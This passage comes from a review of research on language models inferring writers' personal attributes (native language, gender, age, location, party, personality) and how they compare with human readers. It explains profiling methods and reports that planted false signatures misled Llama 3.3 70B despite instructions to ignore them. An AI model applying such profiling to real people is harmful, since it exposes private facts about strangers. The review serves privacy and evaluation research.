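Participants in this survey never had to guess the facts themselves, so it doesn't provide a human baseline for attribute inference. Someone might fail to flag occupation and still guess it correctly when asked. Some of the answers were also debatable. In one comment, the speaker mentions turning 30 and getting more respect for driving people around. The dataset lists the speaker as a taxi driver, but a participant could reasonably doubt that a model could infer this.

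The survey is better evidence of how well people can remove such clues from a text. Participants learned which attribute a comment revealed, then tried to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. Making the clue vaguer or more general worked better.

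### Experts and native language

Most people have far less practice at guessing the native language of someone writing in English than at telling men from women, so the natural comparison here is with experts. Malmasi, Tetreault and Dras (2015), in *Oracle and Human Baselines for Native Language Identification*, recruited ten professors and researchers who spoke several languages and had some exposure to the relevant kinds of writer. Each read 30 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and guessed whether each writer's native language was Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi or Spanish.

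Random guessing would have scored 20%. The experts averaged 37.3%, the best of them scored 53.3%, and their combined vote scored 56.7%. Two versions of the team's system, which combined classifiers trained on features such as letter sequences, words and grammar, scored 66.7% and 73.3%.

The team chose half of the essays because earlier systems usually got them right, and half because those systems did poorly on them. On the easy half, the team's own system got every essay right, while the experts averaged 45%. On the hard half, the better version of the system got seven of 15 right and the best expert got six. Thirty essays are too few for precise figures, and some of the experts said they knew Spanish and Chinese learners' writing but had seen little by the other groups. A teacher with decades of experience with Arabic speakers might do far better on their essays. Still, an average of 45%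 on the easy essays, with only five quite different languages to choose from, suggests that the task is hard even for people who know the field.

Language models now identify a writer's native language very well. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 1,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, with no training examples. It was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. The best earlier system in their comparison, which used a separately trained copy of GPT-2 for each language, had reached 89.0%. Without a list of languages to choose from, GPT-4 still scored 86.7%. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 74.0% with the list, partly because it initially classified 12% of the writers as native English speakers.

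Ng and Markov (2024), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, found that five smaller open models scored 14–57% on the same test without training on the task. They suspected that the essays might have been in GPT-4's training data. The best of the five reached 90.3% after training on labelled essays, so the task does not require a model as large as GPT-4.

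A newer experiment by Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), reported in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, makes memorised essays a less likely explanation. In their main test, they put a sentence before each essay stating the writer's first language, added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the essay's tokens, and repeated this for every candidate language. They chose the language that made the essay most probable, so the model never had to name one. Stropkay and colleagues used the same method to identify novelists, but with a separate model for each novelist instead of one model for all candidates.

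With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the method was right for 96.0% of TOEFL essays by speakers of nine languages. It was right for 92.0% of a second set of learners' essays, which was not public when Meta released the model. The team had masked names, places and nationalities so that the model could not find the writer's origin stated in the text. Asking the same model directly was less accurate at every text length, and with the smaller 8B version it was about half as accurate as the method. The models' predictions evidently contained information about the writers that their direct answers did not reflect. But both models had gone through post-training, so these results don't isolate what they learned from prediction alone.

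Direct answers are also easy to manipulate. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) added false signatures to essays, such as a Spanish name and a Madrid address under an Italian's essay. Although they told Llama 3.3 70B to ignore such hints, its F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) on four languages fell from 96.5 to 24.6. Removing names and places from the unaltered essays barely changed the score, so the model didn't need these clues but relied on them when they were present. Adding a stereotyped remark about espresso or some other national habit lowered the score almost as much as the false signatures did. The model gave an obvious clue far too much weight, like the raters who overestimated how strongly mentions of golf indicate age.

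No one has given experts the full 11-language test, but the gap is so large that current models very probably beat the kind of expert that Malmasi and colleagues recruited. Older software probably did too. Ng and Markov cite a classifier that only counted words and scored 71.1% on the 11 languages, and one with carefully designed language features that scored 88.6%. Word counts also rivalled single readers at guessing gender and age before large language models arrived. A language model may therefore beat one reader at these tasks without any more insight into people than weighted word counts provide. A more informative test would also compare the model with a word-counting classifier and with a vote of several careful readers.

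## Eight personal attributes from Reddit comments: the 2023 ETH Zurich study

The study by Staab and colleagues, where the hook-turn example comes from, is the most often cited source for the claim that language models infer personal facts roughly as well as humans do. It tests eight attributes of real Reddit users, while most earlier tests covered only gender or age. Its comparison with people is less direct than readers might assume from the headline figures, because the people who set the human standard also wrote the answers used to score the models.

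### How the team built the test

The team started from more than a billion Reddit posts written between 2012 and early 2016. They kept comments from 381 forums that seemed likely to reveal something about the writer, such as those for particular cities, professions and stages of life. This left about 1.6 million users. The team picked 520 of them at random, with 5,814 comments in total.

Two of the researchers labelled the profiles themselves to avoid passing personal data to contractors. They recorded whatever they could work out about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status, and rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. At difficulty 1, the text states the fact outright, as in "I am 19 years old". At 2, the fact follows easily, as when someone mentions a wife. At 3, the inference takes some thought, such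 as working out an age from the year the writer finished school. At 4 and 5, the labellers could search the web. In one invented example of difficulty 4, a 23-year-old in Switzerland had to do "RS" before university. RS is military recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is male.

The labellers produced 1,184 labels, and the team tested models on the 1,066 that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about. The test therefore covers about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 users).

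The researchers then gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each user's comments, with dates but without forum names. They told each model to reason step by step and rank its three best guesses for each attribute. They counted a guessed age as correct if it was within five years of the label. They did not count a correct but vaguer answer, such as "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland.

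### What GPT-4 got right

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and at least one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%.

| Attribute | Labels tested | GPT-4's first guess correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7 |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5 |
| Location | 232 | 86.2 |
| Age | 120 | 78.3 |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6 |
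| Education | 115 | 67.8 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5 |

The three-guess figure makes the models look better than they are, because some attributes have very few possible values. The form offered two options for sex and four for relationship status, so three guesses about sex will almost always include the right answer. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) points out the same problem in a similar test, where a model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. For how often people got social support, accuracy rose from 39.6% with one guess to 81.1% with three, which the paper attributes to the small number of possible answers.

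The 97.8% for sex is not directly comparable with the 75.7% that single raters achieved on English tweets, because the Twitter raters had to guess for every user. The Reddit labellers were confident about the sex of only 279 of the 520 users, and they rated 226 of those cases as difficulty 1 or 2. Excluding sex from the attributes lowers GPT-4's overall accuracy on first guesses to about 81%.

Most of the test is easy. The text stated the fact outright for 303 of the 1,066 labels, and the fact followed easily from the text for another 531. Only 58 labels had a difficulty of 4 or 5. The headline accuracy therefore mostly measures whether a model can read a few pages of comments and pick up fairly plain clues. That ability is useful to anyone profiling strangers, but it is much less striking than inferring a location from a mention of a hook turn.

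Accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose, but GPT-4 did better at difficulty 4 than at 3. According to the team, this is because difficulty 4 often depends on an obscure fact, such as where people drink a particular local drink, while difficulty 3 takes more reasoning. GPT-4 could often supply such facts without looking them up, as a labeller had to, and this is probably its clearest advantage over an unaided reader.

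GPT-4 can also infer one trait from others. In a side experiment, the team took 1,000 foreign-born people in New York from a US census survey, gave GPT-4 a few facts about each, such as income and occupation, and asked it to guess another. Without any examples, it was nearly as accurate as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records at guessing birthplace, income and sex. So once GPT-4 infers someone's job from their comments, it can make a reasonable guess about their income without other clues in the text.

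Larger models did better. The version of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) was right 51% of the time, and the version with 70 billion was right 66% of the time. We would expect this if better predictors infer more about authors. But larger models are also better at following instructions and recalling facts, so the trend only weakly supports that explanation. Refusals also lowered some scores. Google's PaLM-2 models declined 10.7% of requests, while OpenAI's and Meta's models declined none.

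### Why the labels set a ceiling

The answer key consists of human labellers' judgments, so GPT-4's 85.5% measures only how often it agreed with them, and no model can outscore them. If the labellers were right 95% of the time, a model that was always right would score 95%, while one that repeated all their mistakes would score 100%.

It is fairer to compare GPT-4's rate of agreement with one labeller to the other labeller's rate. Both labellers worked through the same quarter or so of the dataset, and both were at least quite certain about 246 attributes. They agreed on 222 of these, or 90%. Only seven of the 24 disagreements were serious, such as "single" versus "in a relationship". Most of the others were differences in precision, such as Boston versus Massachusetts, or choices between neighbouring categories.

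Staab and colleagues report that GPT-4's first guess was right for 92.7% of the 222 labels on which the two labellers agreed, or about 206 of them. They give no score for the 24 labels on which the labellers disagreed. Depending on how many of those 24 GPT-4 matched, it agreed with a given labeller on between 84% and 93% of all 246 labels. The two labellers agreed with each other on 90%, so GPT-4 was roughly as good as a second careful reader and may have been slightly better or slightly worse.

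It did this without the forum names or a search engine, both of which the labellers had. The labellers' screen also listed the attributes that could be guessed from each user's forums.

On the other hand, the choice of test items favours the labellers. If neither of them could infer a user's age, the test excluded it, even if GPT-4 could have worked it out. Roughly three-quarters of the possible facts were excluded because they had no confident label. The test therefore omits the facts that would show whether models can find things in a text that careful people miss.

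The savings noted earlier, about a hundredfold in cost and 240-fold in time, are easier to establish. The time figure depends on running eight requests at once. If the requests had run one at a time, GPT-4 would have been about 30 times faster than a person. The human labellers also had more to do, since they rated every label for certainty and difficulty.

### The 51 labels that needed a forum name

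For 51 labels, the labellers ticked a box to show they had relied on the forum's name. The labelling guidelines give the example of a commenter who mentions the corner of 22nd and Flanders. If a web search finds nothing but the comment is in the Portland forum, the labeller can enter Portland and tick the box. Staab and colleagues write that GPT-4 inferred "many" of these 51 labels from the text alone.

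These 51 cases are the study's best evidence that GPT-4 sometimes did better than its labellers. The labels rest on information GPT-4 didn't have, so it could succeed where a person with only the text would have failed. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 51 it got right. The guidelines also let labellers tick the box when the forum name confirmed a strong suspicion they already had, so they might have guessed many of these correctly from the text alone.

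A simple way to settle this would be to give the 51 profiles to new readers with the forum names hidden. But the team has kept the Reddit dataset private to protect the users, and *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a dataset of transcribed speech, notes that the Reddit dataset is still unreleased. Even a perfect score on these labels would cover only about 4% of the labels the team collected.

### What remains after anonymisation

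The team next ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool from Microsoft Azure. The tool replaced places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks, even when its confidence in a match was fairly low. GPT-4 then inferred the attributes again from the edited comments. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Its overall accuracy on the five attributes the tool was meant to protect (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income) fell from 81% to 54%.

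| Difficulty | Labels for the five attributes | Original text (%) | Anonymised text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated outright) | 187 | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2 | 61.5 |

The tool reduced accuracy most where the writer had stated the fact outright, and much less at difficulty 3, where the clues lie in dialect, habits and circumstances. One of the study's invented examples is a comment in Singapore English, full of particles such as "la" and "leh". Removing place names from it would hardly hide where the writer lives. Accuracy fell more at difficulty 4, probably because those cases often depend on the name of a local business or event, which the tool removes. At difficulty 5, the number of correct answers fell only from nine to eight.

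This is good evidence that GPT-4 uses indirect clues, especially for location, since a random guess is unlikely to name the right city. The evidence is weaker for age and income, where guessing a common value will often be right. The anonymisation tool may also have missed some direct statements, which would explain part of the remaining accuracy. Nobody tested people on the anonymised comments, so the results can't show that GPT-4 uses indirect clues better than people do.

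Later work used language models to anonymise text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, found that this protected writers better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, argue that rewriting is not enough, because a model can still reason from whatever remains. Their defence also adds text that makes the model refuse to guess, and it cut open models' accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. The remaining clues are still in the text, where a different model or a person could find them.

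### Whether GPT-4 had seen the comments before

The comments were public for years before GPT-4's training, so the model might have memorized some of them. To check, the team took the 720 comments that were at least 100 tokens long, gave models the beginning of each, and asked them to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. The team inspected every close match by hand and found only web addresses, famous jokes, a meme and similar material that appears in many places online. They could not run the check on Anthropic's models.

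This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting the comments, though a model can learn something from a text without being able to repeat it. To use what it had learned, GPT-4 would also have had to connect an unnamed user's comments with facts from elsewhere. The team also tested GPT-4 on 525 new examples, written with its help, which it could not have memorised. It inferred the hidden attribute in 73.7% of them, from 94.7% at difficulty 1 down to 64.7% at difficulty 5. This makes memorisation an even less likely explanation, although GPT-4 may find it easier to interpret clues that it wrote itself.

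### A gender test with independent labels

A test in the study's appendix avoids the ceiling because its labels came with the dataset and did not depend on what the ETH researchers could infer. PAN, an annual competition in text forensics, published the dataset in 2018. It covers 3,000 English-language Twitter users, half of them women, with 100 tweets and a gender label for each.

GPT-4 guessed the gender of 1,900 of these users with no training on the task and was right about 1,715, or 90.2%. The best text-only entry in the 2018 competition had scored 82.2% after training on all 3,000. The two scores were measured on different users because the team did not have access to the competition's test set, but the gap is much wider than the 1.2 points separating the top three entries.

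PAN did not report a human score for these users. The American raters described earlier scored 75.7% individually and 85.8% by majority vote, but they saw only 20 tweets per user. More text would have helped them. In *Bleaching Text*, a word-based classifier gained 12 points when given 200 tweets per user instead of 20. If readers gain about as much, a single reader of 100 tweets would still score below GPT-4, so GPT-4 probably beat the typical reader here. It is much less clear whether GPT-4 would beat a majority vote of several readers who had seen all 100 tweets.

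### A public substitute, and newer models

Because the Reddit dataset is private, most later work uses SynthPAI, a synthetic dataset of 7,823 comments from the same laboratory. To create it, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, had GPT-4 play 300 invented people in 103 discussion threads and told it to hint at each person's background without stating it. Forty people who tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely above chance.

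SynthPAI could have tested whether models do better than people, because every comment comes from a profile with known facts. Human labels, which the team made by checking and correcting GPT-4's suggestions, matched those facts 83% of the time. But the team kept only the 1,110 labels that matched, which removed every case where a labeller was wrong and a model might have been right. GPT-4 scored 76%, the best of 18 models. Because every remaining human label was correct, the test again could not have shown GPT-4 to be better than people.

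The dataset reproduces the main patterns of the original study. Larger models did better, and GPT-4 still got about half of the locations right after anonymisation. The more serious weakness is that the clues came from GPT-4. When it writes as a teenager, it is likely to match its own predictions of how teenagers write, whereas a real teenager may write more formally than a model predicts.

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 the ETH team's prompt and compared its results on SynthPAI with GPT-4's. GPT-5 did better on every attribute, but only by 0.4 points (sex) to 4.5 points (location). GPT-5 is far stronger than GPT-4 at most other tasks, so the small gains suggest that the test's ambiguous clues and strict marking limit scores.

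How answers are marked seems to matter a great deal. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.7% for GPT-4o with the same kind of prompt on 700 SynthPAI labels. GPT-5, a newer model, averaged only about 80% over the eight attributes in the previous test. But Khan and colleagues accepted any compatible answer, including the right country when the label was a city. Differences of less than ten points between papers may therefore be due more to marking than to the models.

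Scores on SynthPAI also leave out people whose attributes a labeller could not infer. For example, only 148 of the 300 profiles have an age label. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) covers all 300. It used a probe to estimate each author's age from a small sample of the internal state of Qwen, a Chinese open model. The estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. They were within five years of the true age for 48% of authors, whereas GPT-4 got 69% of the labelled ages right when asked directly. A probe is a cruder method than asking a strong model, but part of the gap probably comes from including authors whose writing reveals little about them.

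Results outside these datasets are uneven. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred facts about users from what they had typed to a chatbot. Its inferences about where users lived scored high two-thirds of the time, while those about their families scored high less than half the time.

Few studies compare models directly with people. *IP-Dialog* (2025) asked recruited annotators to infer users' attributes from 100 synthetic conversations, choosing from a fixed list, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both outscored them. This was possible because, unlike in the ETH study, the annotators had not written the answer key. The test's weakness, like SynthPAI's, is that the clues are artificial. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 208 real Reddit users who had put their age and sex in the tag beside their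 username. It was right 92.1% of the time, but no human readers attempted the same profiles.

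## Demographic guesses checked against what authors reported

In 2024, researchers tested GPT-3.5 on essays from 2012 profiles on OKCupid, an American dating site. Users had described themselves in these essays and entered their age, sex and ethnicity on a form. Because the answers came from the users, the model could be right where a human labeller would have been wrong, which was not possible in the ETH Zurich test because it used labellers' guesses as the answers.

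### GPT-3.5 and the dating profiles

The researchers showed the model about 300 words from each profile and asked one question at a time, such as whether the author was male or female. The model chose from a fixed list of answers, and the prompt included a few worked examples to get it to answer in a single word. The researchers also recorded the probability it gave to each option, so they could score its confidence as well as its choice. Most of the experiments used 300 profiles, so an accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

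They scored the probabilities with the Brier score. For each possible answer, it squares the difference between the probability the model gave and 1 if the answer is true, or 0 if it is false. It adds these squares for each author, then averages the sums over all authors. The score runs from 0, for complete certainty in the right answers, to 2, for complete certainty in wrong ones. With two options, giving 50% to each always scores 0.5, while giving 80% to "female" scores 0.08 if the author is a woman and 1.28 if the author is a man. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes even more. It becomes infinite if a model gives the true answer zero probability, which GPT-3.5 sometimes did.

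The baseline in the table gives every author the same probabilities, based only on how common each answer is in the population.

| Attribute | Baseline accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4 | 86 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2 | 82 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Education | 55.6 | 79 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
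| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53.2 | 66 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93 | 67 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

GPT-3.5 far outperformed the baseline on both measures for gender, ethnicity and education. To check that it wasn't just relying on statements such as "I'm a guy who...", the researchers removed every profile that contained words indicating the author's gender. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, and they left those profiles out of the main results.

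The profiles had been online for years, so GPT-3.5 might have seen them in training. The researchers therefore repeated the gender test on student essays that were too recent for that, and accuracy fell from 90% to about 80%. Memorised profiles could explain some of the drop, but the students were also writing on set topics, and such essays reveal less about their writers than dating profiles do. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, GPT-4o rarely guessed student writers' gender, but it guessed first-language background for at least 97% of the essays, and 79–86% of those guesses were right.

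No human raters were tested on the dating profiles. The 86% for gender matches what a majority vote of human raters achieved on 20 tweets per author, but people writing to attract a partner probably reveal more than people tweeting about their day, so the match doesn't show how models compare with people at this task.

### How a model can be right more often and still score worse

On age, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by 13 points in accuracy but had a slightly worse Brier score because it was overconfident. Suppose a model is right 66% of the time on a question with two answers. If it gives its choice a probability of 66% every time, its Brier score is 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.45, which beats the baseline. If it gives its choice 86% every time, the score rises to 0.53, which is what GPT-3.5 got. The essays contained some evidence about age, but GPT-3.5 treated that evidence as stronger than it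 was.

Sexuality differs because the model did worse than the baseline even in accuracy. Always answering "straight" would have been right for 93% of the profiles. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 33%, and only 7% belonged to people who weren't straight, so at least 26% belonged to straight people whom it had called gay or bisexual. The question listed the options but not how common each was. A reader who knew that most users were straight would need strong evidence to guess otherwise, but the model evidently did so on too little evidence.

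The two baselines for sexuality are not quite consistent. If 93% of the sample was straight, the baseline's Brier score should have been about 0.13, but a score of 0.29 suggests a share nearer 83%. Always answering "straight" would beat the model in either case, but the recalibrated score of 0.18 improves on the baseline only if the correct baseline score is 0.29.

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right, while keeping their order. GPT-3.5's raw probabilities were too extreme, and recalibrating them helped a great deal on gender, age and sexuality while hardly changing accuracy. On gender, it lowered the score to 0.17. A model that was right 86% of the time and always claimed 86% would have scored 0.24, so GPT-3.5's confidence did help to separate the easy profiles from the hard ones.

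The researchers also briefly tried a version of GPT-4 and found no clear difference in accuracy. This is surprising because accuracy rose steadily with model size in the ETH Zurich study, but a comparison on a few hundred profiles could easily miss a gain of a few points.

### Three exam answers that go against the stereotype

The exam-answer study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, examines one kind of mistake. Three students answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand in a community-college biology exam. The 17-year-old called happiness a concept with numerous interpretations and was content with life but unsure about being happy. The 28-year-old listed a roof, a full belly, a car and a phone. The 45-year-old wanted season tickets for an ice hockey team.

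Six models had to match the three answers to three labels, each giving an age and a gender. The study included 1,081 sessions across all its variations. The table shows results from the basic version, which had 17 to 42 sessions per model, and from a version in which models estimated the teenager's age without labels. An estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

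| Model | Matching accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | Teenager's answer given to an adult (%) | Free estimate correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 8 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | 50 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | 81 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | 81 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 90 | 0 |

Random matching would get a third of the labels right. GPT-4o got all three wrong in 24 of its 42 sessions, while random matching would do so in about 14, so its errors were systematic. It usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old. The models seem to have treated formal, hedged prose as a sign of age, but a teenager writing for a teacher also has reason to be formal. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84% and Claude Fable 5's to 100%, but had no detectable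 effect on the three weakest models.

Claude Fable 5 scored 94% when matching writers to labels and 26% when guessing without them, but the two tasks are very different. Someone who knows that one of three writers is 17 only has to decide which one, so the high matching score doesn't show that Claude could tell the writer's age from the text alone. Without the labels, a sensible reader also considers how many people of each age write paragraphs like this, and most of them are probably older than 20. A guess of 25 could be the best available and still count as wrong, so the low score doesn't show that Claude reasoned badly.

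Claude's matching accuracy also fell, to 69%, when the researcher truthfully said that the answers came from a community-college biology final. The study compares this to stereotyping by institution. The drop may also reflect a reasonable but wrong inference about age, because 17 is young for a college student.

The weakest models were also the most overconfident. DeepSeek V4 reported 88% confidence but was right 23% of the time. After seeing the correct answers, it used the word "stereotype" or a variant in 68 of its 114 explanations. Each session started afresh, so it had no chance to learn from this, but the result shows that a model can readily name a bias and still have it. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

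Three texts chosen to mislead can't show that these models' confidence is worthless. Even a perfectly calibrated reader is wrong about 20% of the texts for which they claim 80% confidence. Someone who tested the reader only on those 20% would find 80% confidence and no correct answers.

GPT-4o, which was most confident when wrong about three exam answers, gave useful confidence ratings on thousands of unselected texts. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had it judge whether 22,265 arguments on the website Debate.org came from Republicans or Democrats, and checked its answers against the party each user had stated on their profile. GPT-4o also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Its F1 score rose from about 0.5, no better than chance, at the lowest rating to above 0.8 at the highest.

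The ages in the exam study are also impossible to check now. The students recorded their ages when they handed in their answers, but the signed originals have gone missing.

### Stereotypes in larger samples

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested for stereotype errors using data from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their entire ChatGPT histories and reported their own age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender, religion or family role, then had Llama 3.3 70B guess each person's age, gender and country from the rest. Its F1 scores, weighted by group size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, which was divided into four brackets. All three were well above the score for always guessing the most common answer.

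The averages don't show which people the model got wrong. It guessed that half of the women were men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It also got the nationality wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often guessing that they were American or British. In its explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of someone young. Human readers make some of the same errors. The Twitter raters described earlier also underestimated older users' ages and took talk of technology as a sign of a man.

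The score for country may partly reflect obvious clues in the text. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so it might not have caught a request for jobs in Lagos. The paper's introduction says that software also removed names and places, but its methods section describes using that software only to count what people had disclosed. Many Brazilians presumably also wrote in Portuguese, which would be enough to guess their country.

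Very short texts reveal much less. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) showed models one tweet at a time, averaging 92 characters, from 1,000 Americans who had answered a survey by the polling company YouGov. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed gender correctly 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "female", and ideology 35% of the time, compared with 31% for always answering "center". On the other seven attributes, including age, education and income, it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

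For race, both figures were 79%. Claude correctly identified 96% of White authors but only 17% of Black and 22% of Hispanic authors. It gave a wrong race to only 4% of White authors, so when it called an author Black, it was probably responding to something in the tweet. Pagan and colleagues' conclusion that it could barely tell the smaller groups apart is therefore slightly too harsh. Claude mostly guessed the majority group, which is the reverse of GPT-3.5's error on sexuality. The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to guess for 76–99% of posts, depending on the attribute, so we can learn almost nothing from their results about what they could infer.

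### People and models reading the same texts

None of these tests had people read the same texts as the model. The most thorough comparison with human readers concerns political party. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) used 500 tweets by American politicians from the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. GPT-4, ten crowd workers per tweet and three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields all received the same instructions. The answer key was the politician's actual party, so the model could score higher than all the human readers.

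| Who guessed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4 |
| Experts, majority of three | 86.0 |
| Crowd workers, most common of ten answers | 85.4 |
| Experts, individual average | 83.0 |
| Classifier based on BERT, an older language model | 80.8 |
| Crowd workers, individual average | 80.4 |
| Word-count classifier | 79.2 |

GPT-4 made 33 errors, compared with 70 for the experts' majority answer. It was also right on every tweet where the human readers had agreed on the right answer. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten workers thought a tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month came from a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican", and when asked why, it connected the message with opposition to abortion. A good political reporter might reason the same way, but GPT-4 gave this explanation after its answer, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer.

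The crowd workers were better than usual because they had to live in the United States, hold Amazon's "Master" qualification and pass control questions. An earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023), reports that workers in a trial run without strict checks did no better than chance. That version used only two experts, neither of whom specialised in American politics, so specialists would be a harder test for the model.

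GPT-4 may also have had the advantage of reading some of the tweets in training with the author's name attached, since the tweets were public and newspapers often quote politicians. Even so, this is good evidence that GPT-4 beat both a vote of screened workers and a vote of political scientists at this task. It is less certain how well GPT-4 would do with other people's writing, because politicians usually want readers to know which side they are on.

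Ordinary people's party affiliation is much harder to infer. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's F1 score for a single argument was 0.65, while the best classifier trained on labelled arguments scored about 0.62. When Lee and colleagues combined each user's arguments and kept only those the model was most confident about, the score rose to 0.75 for political debates and 0.69 for debates on other subjects. Five of the paper's authors also guessed party, and were correct 85% of the time, or 92% by majority vote. Their results can't be compared with the models' scores, because they were reading 50 comments from two openly partisan Reddit forums that the researchers had excluded from the models' test.

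The closest recent comparison for self-reported gender is still the blog-post test by Wen and colleagues. No test from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that makes a similar comparison for age or location using texts by real people. *IP-Dialog* uses synthetic conversations, and its human annotators scored 68.8% on questions that depended on a user's attributes, about the same as Llama 3 70B and well below GPT-4o's 81.8%.

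This gap exists partly because suitable data is scarce. Wang and colleagues used synthetic comments in their survey because existing collections of chatbot conversations don't include verified facts about the users, and gathering such facts raises privacy problems. Zaman and Garimella have shown that people will donate both their conversations and these facts if asked and paid. A study could fill much of the gap by having several careful readers guess the age, gender and country of even 100 consenting donors from the same messages that a model sees.

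## Personality from everyday writing

Researchers can in principle check a writer's age against a record, but no record shows how outgoing or anxious someone is. Psychologists most often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and interest in new experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) and neuroticism (being prone to worry and changes of mood). Each trait is a scale, and most people are near the middle.

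Researchers usually place people on these scales by asking them to rate themselves. The Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, has 44 items, with eight to ten for each trait. Studies of language models treat such self-ratings as the correct answers. When a model's guess differs from a self-rating, the model may have misjudged the writer, or the writer may have answered carelessly or have a mistaken view of themselves.

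### How much the questionnaire's noise matters

Researchers usually report the correlation between a model's guesses and the self-ratings. Random errors in either the guesses or the ratings lower this correlation, and a standard formula estimates by how much.

Suppose each person's questionnaire score x is a stable part plus a random error, and the model's guess y is too. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance between people that comes from the stable part. If the errors are independent of everything else, they don't change the covariance of x and y on average, but they do make both scores more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the errors shrink it by a factor of √(reliability of x × reliability of y). Dividing by that factor reverses the shrinkage:

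r_true = r_observed / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

We can correct an observed correlation of 0.29, for example, using estimates of the reliability of the questionnaire and of the model's guesses. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023) cites a correlation of about 0.79 between people's scores on the Czech version of the Big Five Inventory and their scores two months later, which is an estimate of the questionnaire's reliability. For the model's guesses, we can borrow a split-half reliability (the agreement between scores from two halves of the data) of 0.70 from *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). The corrected correlation is 0.29 / √(0.79 × 0.70), or 0.39.

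That figure estimates how well the guesses would track the trait if they contained no random error, for instance because the model had unlimited text by each person. The real guesses do contain random error, so we should correct only for error in the questionnaire, which gives 0.33.

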